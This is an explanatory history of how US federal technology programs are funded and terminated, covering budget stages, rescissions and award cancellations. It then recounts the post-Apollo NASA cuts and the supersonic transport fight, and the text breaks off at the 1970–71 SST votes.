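# American technology programs that were wound down, and why

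## How federal technology programs are paid for and how they can end

The United States government has paid to develop many technologies, including rockets, reactors, computer networks and chips. It usually does so through programs that Congress creates by law and federal agencies run. Americans often say that such programs never end. Ronald Reagan's famous version of the idea, from a 1964 speech quoted in The Washington Times (2021), was that a government bureau is "the nearest thing to eternal life" on earth.

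The federal government has still ended many technology programs. It cut back the space program as the Apollo Moon project peaked, abandoned a supersonic airliner and the Clinch River nuclear reactor, and closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. It also stopped funding the military's Strategic Computing program, the NSFNET computer network, the SEMATECH consortium of chip makers, the Advanced Technology Program and the Technology Reinvestment Project (both of which shared the cost of companies' research) and, in 2025, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Endings are common outside technology too. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that more than half of the federal agencies created after 1946 had disappeared by the end of 1997.

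A program is terminated when its federal funding or legal existence ends, even if the technology or the organization continues. How hard a program is to terminate depends mostly on where its money is at the time.

### From a law to a payment

Federal spending has four steps, according to a guide to budget terms from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes the budget for Congress. An authorization is a law that creates or continues a program and sets its terms, often including how long it lasts. It commonly approves spending a certain sum but does not provide the money. Congress provides the money through an appropriation, a separate law that lets an agency commit a given amount to a given purpose. The agency incurs an obligation, a binding commitment to pay, when it signs a contract or an award. The outlay is the actual payment, which may come years later.

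There are two exceptions. Some authorization laws provide money directly, with no annual vote, and an appropriation can keep a program going that has no current authorization. CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 authorizations that had expired before 2026 and links $494 billion of that year's appropriations to 512 of them. House and Senate rules may bar members from considering money for an unauthorized program, but these figures show that the rules are a weak barrier. A lapsed authorization leaves a program vulnerable but does not end it.

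Much confusion about cancelled programs comes from mistaking announced awards for obligations. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*, a study of Energy Department money by a science policy group, treats the award as a separate stage. The department picks and announces the winners, then negotiates agreements that legally commit the money, sometimes in installments. A company announced as the recipient of $500 million can therefore have a legal claim to only a small part of it.

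Congress can make appropriations available for one year, for several years or with no time limit ("no-year" money). When a fixed period ends, the agency can no longer commit any money it has not obligated. For most annual money, the period ends on September 30, the last day of the federal fiscal year.

If Congress does not agree on new appropriations in time, it usually passes a stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, which typically keeps money flowing at the previous year's level. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the current resolution holds agencies at their 2026 levels through December 11, 2026. When Congress is deadlocked, existing programs therefore continue by default, including those that a majority might vote to drop if they came up alone.

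### The forms that support takes

Grants and contracts are the simplest tools. The government uses contracts to buy things such as prototypes or studies, and grants to help pay for work that the recipient wants to do and that serves a public purpose. Both often require a cost share, the part of the bill that private participants must pay. *Plan Needed to Meet Statutory Requirements for Clean Energy Demonstration Projects* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that recipients generally pay at least half the cost of the Energy Department's large clean energy demonstrations. In matched consortium funding, several companies pool money for shared research and the government adds to the pool, as it did with SEMATECH.

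With a price guarantee, by contrast, the government promises to pay the difference if a product's market price falls below an agreed level, so it may end up paying nothing. If the agreed price of synthetic oil is $60 a barrel and the market price is $45, the Treasury owes the producer $15 a barrel. At a market price of $65, it owes nothing. The program's cost therefore depends on a price the government does not control, and it is highest when low market prices make the product seem least necessary.

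With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a private lender if the borrower defaults. The appropriation is much smaller than the amount guaranteed because budget authority covers only the estimated subsidy cost, according to GAO's *Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005). The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires agencies to estimate that cost when the loan is made by adding up the expected payments and receipts over the life of the loan, discounted at Treasury interest rates. CBO notes that estimates based on market prices are generally higher because they include the price of the risk that defaults tend to rise when the economy is weak.

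The government can also take equity, a share of ownership. When it restructured a federal loan for the Thacker Pass lithium mine, the Energy Department obtained warrants (rights to acquire shares) for 5 percent of the company Lithium Americas and 5 percent of the joint venture that owns the mine. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the department cited its 2010 loan to Tesla as precedent. Equity has no set end date, so a later administration that dislikes the policy still has to hold the stake, sell it or give it up.

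### Who can end a program

Congress usually ends a program by leaving it out of the next appropriation. Both chambers must pass the spending law, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. In principle, either chamber can cut off a program by refusing to fund it. But Congress bundles programs into a dozen or so large bills, and sometimes into a single one, so opponents rarely get to vote on one program alone. They have to get a single line removed from a bill that everybody needs.

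Congress can also pass a rescission, a law that cancels money it has appropriated but that has not yet been obligated. Like a repeal of the program's founding law, a rescission needs the approval of both chambers and the president. Congress may include one in any bill. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 2025, canceled at least $11 billion in clean energy money from the Energy Department, by the Federation of American Scientists' estimate. The president may also request a rescission by sending Congress a formal message under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The executive branch can then hold the money for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request, and Senate debate is limited. No rescission had been enacted this way since 1992 until President Trump signed the Rescissions Act of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions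 and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

A president has limited formal power to end a program alone. The annual budget request is a proposal, and Congress may fund what the president wanted to drop. President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had provided for some programs, and he lost every case that courts decided on the merits, according to *"Pocket Rescissions" Are Illegal*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal research group. That fight led to the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

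The limits are now in dispute again. In a "pocket rescission" the president sends the message so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up, whatever Congress does. The White House budget office defends this from the text of the 1974 act, which forbids the president to carry a temporary delay in spending across the end of a fiscal year and has no such ban for rescission requests. GAO reads the same act the other way: it orders agencies to make the money available unless Congress cancels it, and nobody can make expired money available. GAO concedes that its own position "has evolved over time", though it has held this one since at least 2018. I

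The Trump administration used the method on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025. The Supreme Court let the money lapse, but according to SCOTUSblog, its brief order addressed whether the 1974 act barred private groups from suing and did not decide whether the method was legal. In September 2026 the administration used the method again on about $810 million of domestic money. The targets included two education programs for migrant families that Congress had funded over the administration's objections, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). States and grant recipients have sued. If the courts allow the method, a president will not need a vote in Congress to end a program that depends on expiring money. No-year money is safer because it does not expire.

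An agency can cancel its own awards without agreement from Congress. Many federal agreements allow termination for convenience, which lets the government end an award without showing fault. An agency may instead declare an award void on the ground that the agreement was never lawful. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that it was terminating 321 awards for 223 projects, worth over $7.5 billion. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion*, cites poor documentation and notes that the previous administration had made 26 percent of the awards between the election and the inauguration. The Federation of American Scientists sees political motives, and a judge agreed in a suit over seven of the grants and blocked those cancellations. Most recipients must go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but cannot restore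 an award.

Cancelling an award can take a long time to complete after it is announced. Utility Dive, citing GAO's findings, reported that of about 100 clean energy demonstrations, the administration had marked 35, worth $6.4 billion, for termination, but by November 2025 the office in charge had not released any of that money from its commitments. Cancellation also does not undo the appropriation. The money returns to the agency, which must still use it for the purpose Congress set. The Energy Department has offered up to $350 million from its carbon capture programs, some of it freed by cancelled awards, for work on coal plants, and critics question whether the law allows this.

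Congress has started to resist the use of this route. The department must now give the appropriations committees three business days' notice before it terminates an award of more than $1 million. The stopgap law that runs to December 11 also blocks a proposed White House rule that would widen agencies' power to cancel grants. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48.

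Other programs end without anyone having to cancel them, because their own law sets an end date, called a sunset. This reverses the usual burden, since supporters need a new law to keep the program and opponents need only block it. The effect depends on the wording. An organization will close if the law says it ceases to exist on that date, but little or nothing may change if only the authorization of money expires, as the CBO count shows.

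A program can also end because its recipients stop asking for money. If a consortium's members decide that they no longer need or want federal money, the program loses its lobby, and its funding ends if Congress does nothing. This is one way to complete a weaning, a planned reduction in federal money while private or other funders take over. The agency can also transfer the work to private operators, provided that it is willing to give up the work, firms expect to make money from it, and Congress at least does not object.

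### A worked example

Suppose Congress appropriates $10 billion for a technology program. The agency signs agreements that commit it to pay $3 billion, and it has paid $1 billion of that when a new majority that wants to end the program takes control of Congress.

If a $10 billion program has spent $1 billion and obligated (legally committed) another $2 billion, Congress can pass a law canceling the remaining $7 billion. Rescissions reach only unobligated money, so the government still owes the $2 billion as recipients do the work. The $1 billion already spent will not come back unless there was fraud or a breach of the award's terms.

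The agency might reduce the $2 billion by terminating the agreements. If the recipients have done $500 million of work that they have not yet billed, and closing down their projects costs $200 million, the government pays $700 million and frees $1.3 billion. Congress can also rescind the freed money if it has not expired. Lawsuits may increase the amount the government has to pay.

Loan guarantees can cost the government money after a program is repealed. Repeal stops new guarantees, but the existing ones are contracts with lenders and last as long as the loans do. Suppose that half of the $1 billion already paid out went into a reserve against losses on $5 billion of private loans, and that borrowers default on $2 billion four years after repeal. The government pays the lenders and recovers $800 million by selling the plants, for a loss of $1.2 billion. The reserve covers $500 million, and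 the Treasury pays the other $700 million under standing authority in the 1990 act, with no new vote. A price guarantee can also cost the government money after repeal, until its contract expires.

A program that commits its money slowly is more exposed to cuts by Congress. The infrastructure law of 2021 gave the Energy Department $71 billion for clean energy, but by December 17, 2025, the department had obligated only 33 percent of it and paid out 4.8 percent. Four other agencies that GAO examined in *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act and Inflation Reduction Act* (2026), including the Department of Transportation, moved faster and had obligated most of their money under that law or the climate law of 2022. Committing money quickly gives less protection against an agency's new leadership, which can cancel agreements its predecessors signed.

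### Funding, organization and activity

Three separate things can end: the federal money, the organization that spent it, and the activity itself. The political scientist Peter deLeon drew a similar distinction in the 1970s. According to *What Happens after Program Termination?* (Krause, Yi and Feiock, 2014), he separated functions, organizations, policies and programs, and held that programs are the easiest to end and functions the hardest.

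Lewis's examples from 1995 support this. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and work moved to the Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines also lost its staff and most of its functions, which is much rarer.

Private firms may want to continue the work of a federal technology program, which is seldom true of a regulatory agency's work. SEMATECH gave up its federal money and kept operating. The NSFNET backbone shut down, and its traffic moved to commercial networks. The American supersonic airliner project ended when its funding did, and no company took it over.

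## The cuts after Apollo, 1966 to 1973

Apollo was the American project to land people on the Moon. President Kennedy proposed it to Congress on May 25, 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human into space, and set the end of the decade as the deadline. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a civilian agency then less than three years old, ran the project. The first landing was on July 20, 1969, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

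The cuts began under Lyndon Johnson, about four years before the first Moon landing. His successor, Richard Nixon, who was president for all six landings, usually gets the blame for them.

### The decline in numbers

NASA's appropriation peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, according to NASA (2023). Its workforce peaked the same year at about 411,000 people. Of these, 34,300 were civil servants and the rest worked for contractors. By 1968, the year before the first Moon landing, the workforce had fallen 40 percent to 246,200.

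The dollar figures below come from the *Historical NASA Budget Dataset* of The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group. The dataset adjusts for inflation using NASA's index of aerospace costs. The workforce figures are NASA's and include contractors. A dash marks a year without a comparable total.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation (billions) | In 2025 dollars (billions) | Share of federal spending | Total workforce |
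|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | $5.10 | $70.1 | 3.52% | 379,600 |
| 1965 | $5.25 | $69.8 | 4.31% | 411,000 |
| 1966 | $5.18 | $64.9 | 4.41% | 396,000 |
| 1967 | $4.97 | $59.4 | 3.45% | 309,100 |
| 1968 | $4.59 | $52.0 | 2.65% | 246,200 |
| 1969 | $4.00 | $42.9 | 2.31% | – |
| 1970 | $3.75 | $37.6 | 1.92% | – |
| 1971 | $3.31 | $31.3 | 1.61% | about 150,000 |
| 1972 | $3.31 | $29.6 | 1.48% | – |
| 1973 | $3.41 | $28.8 | 1.35% | – |
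| 1974 | $3.04 | $24.0 | 1.21% | – |

Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so Johnson signed the spending laws through fiscal 1969. About three-fifths of the constant-dollar fall in NASA's budget between 1964 and 1974 had happened by then.

Some of the decline came from the end of a building project. NASA built four centers from the ground up in its first decade, and its construction money fell from $776 million in fiscal 1963 to $36 million in fiscal 1968. Lower construction spending accounts for about a third of the drop in NASA's appropriation between 1965 and 1968. Engineers who had finished designing a rocket were also bound to move on to other work.

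The rest of the fall in NASA's budget had less to do with space. Federal spending doubled between 1966 and 1974, and most of the growth went to the Vietnam War and then to social programs such as Medicare, the health insurance for older Americans that began in 1966. *NASA Historical Data Book* (Gawdiak and Fedor, 1994) attributes the decline to NASA's success in overtaking the Soviet program, which left the public less eager for new feats, and to the war, which strained the budget, burdened the economy and took up the public's attention. Inflation made the cuts deeper. Between 1965 and 1974 NASA's appropriation fell by 42 percent in current dollars while aerospace costs rose by nearly 70 percent, so the agency's purchasing power fell by about two-thirds.

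### Johnson's last budgets and the Saturn V

As a senator, Johnson had led the hearings that followed the Soviet Sputnik satellites of 1957, and he continued to support the Moon landing. He was much less willing to pay for anything after it. His budgets did include some work on later projects, and Congress did much of the cutting, so John Logsdon (2014) slightly overstates the case in *Lessons from the Past* when he writes that Johnson refused to approve any of NASA's proposals for the period after Apollo.

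Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, reports that for fiscal 1968 Congress provided $253 million of the $454.7 million the administration requested for Apollo Applications, the program that became the Skylab space station. Congress also cut funding for NERVA, a nuclear rocket engine, and eliminated Voyager, an unmanned mission to Mars (unrelated to the later probes of that name). Apollo itself lost less than 2 percent. The next year Apollo Applications got $150 million of the $439.6 million requested, while Apollo got all but $14 million of its $2.039 billion. Because Congress protected Apollo, which had a deadline, at the expense of the programs meant to follow it, NASA had few other funded programs when the astronauts landed.

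The most important cut was to the Saturn V, the rocket that launched the Moon missions. NASA had committed $5.1 billion to its development by 1968 and expected to fly it for many years. In August 1968 James Webb, NASA's administrator, declined to buy parts for any rocket beyond the fifteenth. Suppliers needed orders years ahead for a rocket this large, so each month without them made a restart harder and more expensive. Nixon could have reversed Webb's decision in 1969 but chose not to, and NASA announced the formal suspension of production in January 1970. Logsdon attributes the halt to Nixon, although Webb's decision came first.

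Two of the fifteen Saturn V rockets had flown unmanned tests, and NASA had assigned the other thirteen to Apollo 8 through Apollo 20. In 1969 it decided to launch Skylab on a Saturn V too, which left one Apollo flight without a rocket, so it canceled Apollo 20 in January 1970.

### Nixon's first decisions

Johnson had deliberately left the decision about what to do after Apollo to his successor. Nixon gave it to the Space Task Group, a committee led by Vice President Spiro Agnew. On August 4, 1969, two weeks after the first landing, NASA presented the group with a plan for a human mission to Mars that would leave Earth on November 12, 1981. The group's report to Nixon proposed a lunar base, stations in orbit around the Earth and Moon, a reusable shuttle and an eventual trip to Mars. Nixon approved none of these proposals at the time.

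In a statement on March 7, 1970, Nixon said that space was to become "a normal and regular part of our national life" and that its budget would have to fit "within a rigorous system of national priorities." Logsdon calls this the Nixon space doctrine and considers it the decisive break. Apollo had formally held the highest national priority, but from then on NASA had to compete for money like any other agency.

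In the summer of 1970 NASA had six landings left to fly, Apollo 14 through 19. According to AmericaSpace's *'A Nation of Quitters'* (2015), the agency could fly four, pause for Skylab and fly the last two in 1974, or it could cancel those two and keep their rockets for later use. Thomas Paine, who had succeeded Webb, submitted his resignation on July 28, before NASA had decided. On September 2 NASA announced that it would cancel two landings, and it renumbered the remaining flights so that Apollo 17 became the last.

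NASA had already built the rockets for the cancelled flights, so cancellation saved only the cost of preparing and flying the missions. The agency's budget was too small for everything, and it wanted even that money for its next program. No law ended the last two flights, and the Planetary Society's *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (2014) summarizes Logsdon's finding that NASA itself chose to cancel them and that Paine gave up the Saturn V to make room for a shuttle and a station.

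In a letter quoted in Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, lunar scientists warned George Miller, chairman of the House space committee, that with fewer missions lunar science might "fail in its chief purpose". They also complained that the savings would go to an unapproved project "for whose scientific value there is no consensus", meaning the shuttle. Miller, whose committee did not control appropriations, replied that it had tried to add $220 million for lunar exploration to the authorization bills for fiscal 1970 and 1971.

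### The argument over Apollo 16 and 17

In December 1969, after two landings, Nixon said he saw no need to go to the Moon six more times. He had little interest in more landings, and after an explosion aboard Apollo 13 nearly killed its crew in April 1970, he also feared a disaster. According to The Planetary Society's *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration*, he tried hard during 1971 to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 until his advisers talked him out of it.

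One of these advisers was Caspar Weinberger, deputy director of the White House budget office, who was known for cutting spending. On August 12, 1971, five days after Apollo 15 returned, he wrote the president a memo, *Future of NASA* (Weinberger, 1971). It described tentative plans to drop both flights and to eliminate or sharply reduce Skylab, the shuttle and many other programs. He thought this would be a mistake.

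He explained in the memo that NASA was on the list because the budget office could control only 28 percent of the federal budget from year to year, and all of NASA was in that part. The rest, which included welfare and interest on the national debt, grew automatically. The office was cutting NASA, he wrote, "because it is cuttable, not because it is doing a bad job". He asked Nixon to judge programs on their merits, and he warned that NASA's teams would be very hard to reassemble after a long stoppage.

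Weinberger also argued that cancelling two Moon flights so soon after a triumph would support a belief, at home and abroad, "that our best years are behind us". He did not insist on flying them, but said that if the administration cancelled them, it should announce the shuttle, NERVA or some other major project at the same time. He also offered to find cuts elsewhere to keep NASA's budget at $3.3 to $3.4 billion a year, $400 million to $500 million above the existing plan.

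Nixon agreed with the memo and approved the money, according to a White House reply dated September 13. Congress appropriated $3.31 billion for fiscal 1972 and $3.41 billion for fiscal 1973, almost exactly what Weinberger had proposed. Apollo 16 flew in April 1972 and Apollo 17 that December.

### The shuttle and the nuclear rocket

On January 5, 1972, Nixon approved the space shuttle, a partly reusable vehicle that would carry crews and cargo into low Earth orbit. It was the only item on the Space Task Group's list that he approved, and it was smaller and cheaper than NASA had wanted.

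The shuttle's great political advantage was that it did not need a destination. George Low, then NASA's acting administrator, had argued in October 1970 that with a shuttle the country could keep sending people into space "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal." An Apollo-style goal would have required Nixon to defend a large sum for a decade, while the shuttle's supporters hoped it could proceed on a flat budget. Alexander Flax, who chaired a panel of outside scientists reviewing the idea, reported in October 1971 that most of its members doubted this. They thought such a large and risky program needed a long national commitment like Apollo's, which was "certainly not now apparent". The warning proved sound, and the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll later judged the shuttle a costly failure.

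The NERVA engine heated hydrogen in a nuclear reactor instead of burning it, which promised about twice the propulsion efficiency of existing rockets. NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission had built a test site for it at Jackass Flats, Nevada. The engine was best suited to sending heavy loads far from Earth, and its main purpose was a Mars mission, which Nixon had rejected. The Saturn V, the obvious rocket to launch it, was out of production.

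NASA ended NERVA in January 1973, although Weinberger had praised it alongside the shuttle in his memo. Its chief defender in the Senate, Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, retired the same month, and the office that ran the program closed later that year. NERVA had continued through five years of reduced appropriations as research toward a possible mission, but the remaining case for it was weak once the administration had settled on a program confined to low orbit.

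### Why the cuts were possible

Kennedy's goal had a clear endpoint. This made Apollo easier to manage because, as NASA's managers recognized, nobody could dispute for long whether it had succeeded. It also meant that the original argument for funding Apollo would no longer apply after a known date, unlike the argument for an open-ended program to "advance space technology."

The rivalry that had justified the goal faded too. The United States settled the contest so clearly by landing first that, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, the space race "was seldom mentioned again". Relations with Moscow were also improving, and in 1975 American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit. Nixon had used Apollo 11 in his foreign policy but saw little benefit in repeating the landing.

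In polls, more Americans opposed paying for Moon and Mars landings than supported it, despite the crowds at the launches. When Gallup polled Americans in 1961 about spending $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, 58 percent were opposed and 33 percent in favor. In July 1969, the month of the Moon landing, 53 percent opposed setting aside money for a landing on Mars and 39 percent favored it. Kennedy had gone ahead despite such numbers, but in January 1970 Nixon told Paine that the polls and the people he talked to showed a mood "for cuts in space."

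Critics also objected to space spending on moral grounds. On the eve of the Apollo 11 launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a protest at the launch site and asked that the money go to food, housing and medical care instead. According to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, NASA administrator Thomas Paine answered that if not launching would solve poverty, "then we would not push that button." Cancelling Apollo would not have solved poverty, but Nixon took the comparison seriously. While his staff drafted the March 1970 statement on space policy, he told them he did not want to appear to be taking money from social programs to pay for "spectacular crash programs" in space.

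All of this mattered more because the next mission had no coalition behind it. The scientists wanted more landings and distrusted the shuttle, while NASA's leaders were willing to give up landings to get the shuttle. The contractors had no common interest either. *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1974/75*, the Aerospace Industries Association's yearbook, lists $369 million in NASA contracts for Grumman, which built the lunar lander, in fiscal 1969 and $12 million in fiscal 1973. Over the same period McDonnell Douglas went from $208 million to $272 million and Martin Marietta from $56 million to $192 million, largely through Skylab and the Viking probes to Mars. Grumman might have fought harder if its military contracts had not grown from $417 million to $1.1 billion by 1971.

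### Why they stopped

Measured in 2025 dollars, NASA's budget stopped falling around 1975 and stayed between $22 billion and $25 billion until 1986, through three more presidents and two changes of party. Nixon approved Weinberger's budget floor in 1971. The appropriation still fell slightly below it, to $3.04 billion in fiscal 1974, but Nixon's approval ended the talk of closing down human spaceflight altogether.

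Jobs were a large part of the reason. Direct employment in the aerospace industry fell from 1.5 million in 1968 to 922,000 in 1972, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1973/74*. Cuts to the space program were only one cause. Military and airliner orders were also falling, and Congress added to the losses in 1971 by ending funding for the supersonic transport. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, the Apollo launch workforce halved between 1968 and mid-1970. The center's director had expected to manage much of the reduction by not replacing people who left. In his memo, Weinberger cited the engineers' poor job prospects elsewhere as a reason to keep them working on the shuttle and NERVA.

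The electoral argument is harder to establish. Nixon faced re-election in November 1972, and California, his home state, had the most electoral votes. It had also received over 43 percent of NASA's contract money between 1961 and 1968. John Ehrlichman, his chief domestic adviser, later recalled that space jobs in closely contested states gave the program an importance beyond its budget. Weinberger did not mention elections, but the timing and location of the shuttle work fit the argument. North American Rockwell, based in California, won the contract for the shuttle's orbiter in July 1972. Its NASA business had fallen from $681 million in fiscal 1969 to $175 million in fiscal 1972, and rose to $318 million the next year.

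Prestige is the best documented of the three motives, because Weinberger put it in writing to Nixon, who agreed with him. It also did not cost much to satisfy, since Nixon wanted Americans to keep flying in space but did not much mind where they went. "I don't give a damn about space," he told an adviser in 1971, according to The Space Review.

### How much was Nixon's doing

Logsdon concedes that Johnson made the largest percentage cut in NASA's share of the budget. By his count, that share fell from 19 percent of non-defense discretionary spending (the part that Congress votes on each year) in 1966 to just above 8 percent when Nixon took office, and then to about 6 percent by mid-1973. But Logsdon argues that Johnson was putting off a decision, while Nixon deliberately gave NASA a lower priority.

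The distinction seems too generous to Johnson. Putting off a decision about a production line is a way of closing it, and by 1969 Congress had cut most of the money for the programs meant to follow Apollo. Weinberger's explanation, that NASA shrank because it was in the part of the budget that officials could cut, accounts for the cuts under both presidents better than Nixon's personal indifference does. Gawdiak and Fedor's emphasis on Vietnam and public fatigue also fits a decline that started in the mid-1960s.

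Logsdon is more convincing about why NASA's funding never recovered. A different president could have restarted the Saturn V in 1969 or chosen a lunar base over a shuttle, and Nixon heard proposals for both. By choosing a vehicle without a mission, he committed NASA to decades of paying for the shuttle, and later for the station it was meant to serve, which left little money for exploration. Logsdon concedes that Nixon may have read the public's wishes correctly.

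### What was lost and what survived

NASA permanently lost the ability to build the Saturn V. It still had the drawings and two unused rockets that became museum exhibits, but building more would have required tooling, thousands of suppliers and people who knew which steps the drawings left out. The factories turned to other work, and the workers dispersed. The rocket last flew on May 14, 1973, carrying Skylab. American astronauts then stayed in low Earth orbit for more than four decades. NERVA's engineers also dispersed before any of their engines had flown.

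NASA reused much of the rest. Skylab's three crews rode to orbit in leftover Apollo spacecraft, as did the Americans who met a Soviet crew in orbit in 1975. The shuttle program took over the Moon program's launch pads and assembly building in Florida.

The cuts affected NASA itself least. Between 1965 and 1971 its contractors' workforce fell by two-thirds, from 376,700 to 122,000, while its own staff fell by less than a fifth, from 34,300 to 28,000. Its landholdings barely shrank. It closed only one major center in these years, the Electronics Research Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1970, less than four years after construction began. The Department of Transportation took over the buildings.

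## The supersonic transport and the Clinch River reactor

After the Moon landings, the White House and Congress both wanted to spend less on space, but Congress ended two other large projects of the period against the sitting president's wishes. In 1971 it stopped the supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner designed to fly faster than sound, while Richard Nixon was telephoning members to save it. In 1983 it stopped the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a nuclear power plant in Tennessee that Ronald Reagan supported. Unlike Apollo, both projects were supposed to lead to products that companies would buy, so their supporters had to argue that they would be profitable.

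### Kennedy's supersonic airliner

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, the Concorde. On June 4, 1963, Pan American, a leading American airline, disclosed that it had taken options on six of them, and President Kennedy announced an American program the next day. According to *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976), the Americans wanted a clear technical lead. Their plane would carry 298 passengers at 1,800 miles an hour, compared with 112 at about 1,400 for the Concorde. Friction with the air at the higher speed would overheat aluminum, so the designers had to use titanium, which costs more and is harder to work.

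The Stanford Research Institute, whose estimates Kennedy's proposal used, had found "no economic justification for an SST program", according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of scientists' role in the dispute. Kennedy warned Congress that engineers might not solve the technical problems, that the plane might not make money, and that the public might not put up with the noise. He set points at which the government could change course or stop.

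Kennedy capped the federal contribution at $750 million, which was to cover 75 percent of the cost, and expected the manufacturers to pay the rest. Within two weeks General Electric and three other companies told the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which ran the program, that they did not think they could take part on those terms. The agency at first refused to change them but later gave way. On December 31, 1966, it chose Boeing to build the airframe and General Electric to build the engines. The government now took on 90 percent of the cost and applied the new share retroactively to the design work the companies had just finished.

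Airlines reserved 122 planes, mostly for a refundable deposit of $200,000 each. At the FAA's request, American carriers later added money they could lose. That money and the payments for the last ten reservations came to $58.5 million, about 6 percent of the roughly $1 billion eventually spent on the project. Over the same years, the expected price of each plane rose from $10–15 million to $60–80 million.

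The government was to recover its investment through royalties on sales. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, who had studied the contract, noted in the Congressional Record (1971) that the royalties depended on the plane meeting criteria such as titanium construction.

Boeing had won with a "swing wing", which would spread out for takeoff and landing and fold back for supersonic flight. The machinery that held and moved the wing proved too heavy, and in October 1968 the company switched to an ordinary fixed wing. The FAA then had to choose among a plane of the original size that would cost more to run, a larger and louder one, and cancellation. It chose the larger plane, and the design grew to 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target and as heavy as a Boeing 747.

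### Noise, ozone and the withheld reviews

A plane flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the plane along its whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Kennedy's proposal limited the boom's pressure to 1.5 pounds per square foot while cruising and 2 pounds during acceleration. It compared 2.5 pounds to thunder at close range. Boeing's final design would have produced about 2 pounds while cruising and 3.5 during acceleration.

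The FAA had tested public reaction in 1964 by sending booms of about 1.3 pounds over Oklahoma City eight times a day for five months. In a poll afterward, 73 percent of residents thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. But more than 15,000 people had complained, and the government paid $218,000 for damage such as broken glass and plaster. The poll gave some hope for the plane Kennedy had described, but Boeing's design would have been much louder. The agency had become less concerned about the noise. "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom," an unnamed official told the New York Times in 1966.

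Organized opposition started with William Shurcliff, who worked at a physics laboratory run by Harvard and MIT. In March 1967 he and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which Shurcliff ran from his home on evenings and weekends. He sent press releases to about 200 newspapers, drew maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes, and compiled a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies. The league never had more than a few thousand members, but it provided most of the money for the campaign against the American plane.

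When Nixon took office in 1969, he ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport. Panels of senior officials concluded in one that the foreign threat was not materializing, that the plane's ability to compete was in serious doubt, and that a very high percentage of the people under its path would find the sonic booms intolerable. In the other, outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead with the program in September 1969, saying he wanted the United States to continue to lead the world in air transport.

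The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin forced the release of the officials' papers later that year, but Congress did not see the Garwin report until August 1971, after the project had ended. Garwin testified anyway when committees invited him, and told them that one SST would make as much noise on takeoff as 50 jumbo jets that met the new noise limits for ordinary airliners. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had recommended against the plane in 1969 but defended it in 1970, telling a congressman that he was "a soldier" and would support the president's decision.

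The dispute over the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, came late. In May 1970 Russell Train, head of the White House's own Council on Environmental Quality, testified that the exhaust of 500 supersonic airliners might raise the water vapor at their cruising height by 50 to 100 percent over several years. He thought this could destroy some ozone and warm the surface. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, the plane's chief opponent in the Senate, turned this into a warning about skin cancer, as The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204* reported.

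Train was right to raise the problem but had probably picked the wrong chemical. In 1971 Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, showed that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were a more likely danger. Two prototypes could not have done this damage, and Nixon promised not to allow production until the government had settled the environmental questions. But production was the program's goal, and opponents did not trust the promise.

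### The votes of 1970 and 1971

For years the Senate had easily approved funding for the SST. Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, the senators from Washington State, where Boeing was based, chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars in other spending. After Proxmire got 19 senators to vote against the plane in 1967, Magnuson boasted that he could have won over half of them if he had needed their votes.

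In May 1970 the House approved funding for the supersonic transport (SST) by only 176 votes to 172, and the plane became an issue in that year's congressional elections. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had served in the Transportation Department, helped bring environmental groups together in the Coalition Against the SST. The coalition persuaded 15 prominent economists, from the free-market advocate Milton Friedman to the liberal John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the project. The department sent each member of Congress a map of the subcontracts their state could expect. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, responded with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received in subcontracts.

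The Senate voted 52 to 41 against the SST on December 3, 1970. The House still supported it, so the two chambers agreed to fund it only through March 1971 and then vote on it separately, a rare opportunity for its opponents.

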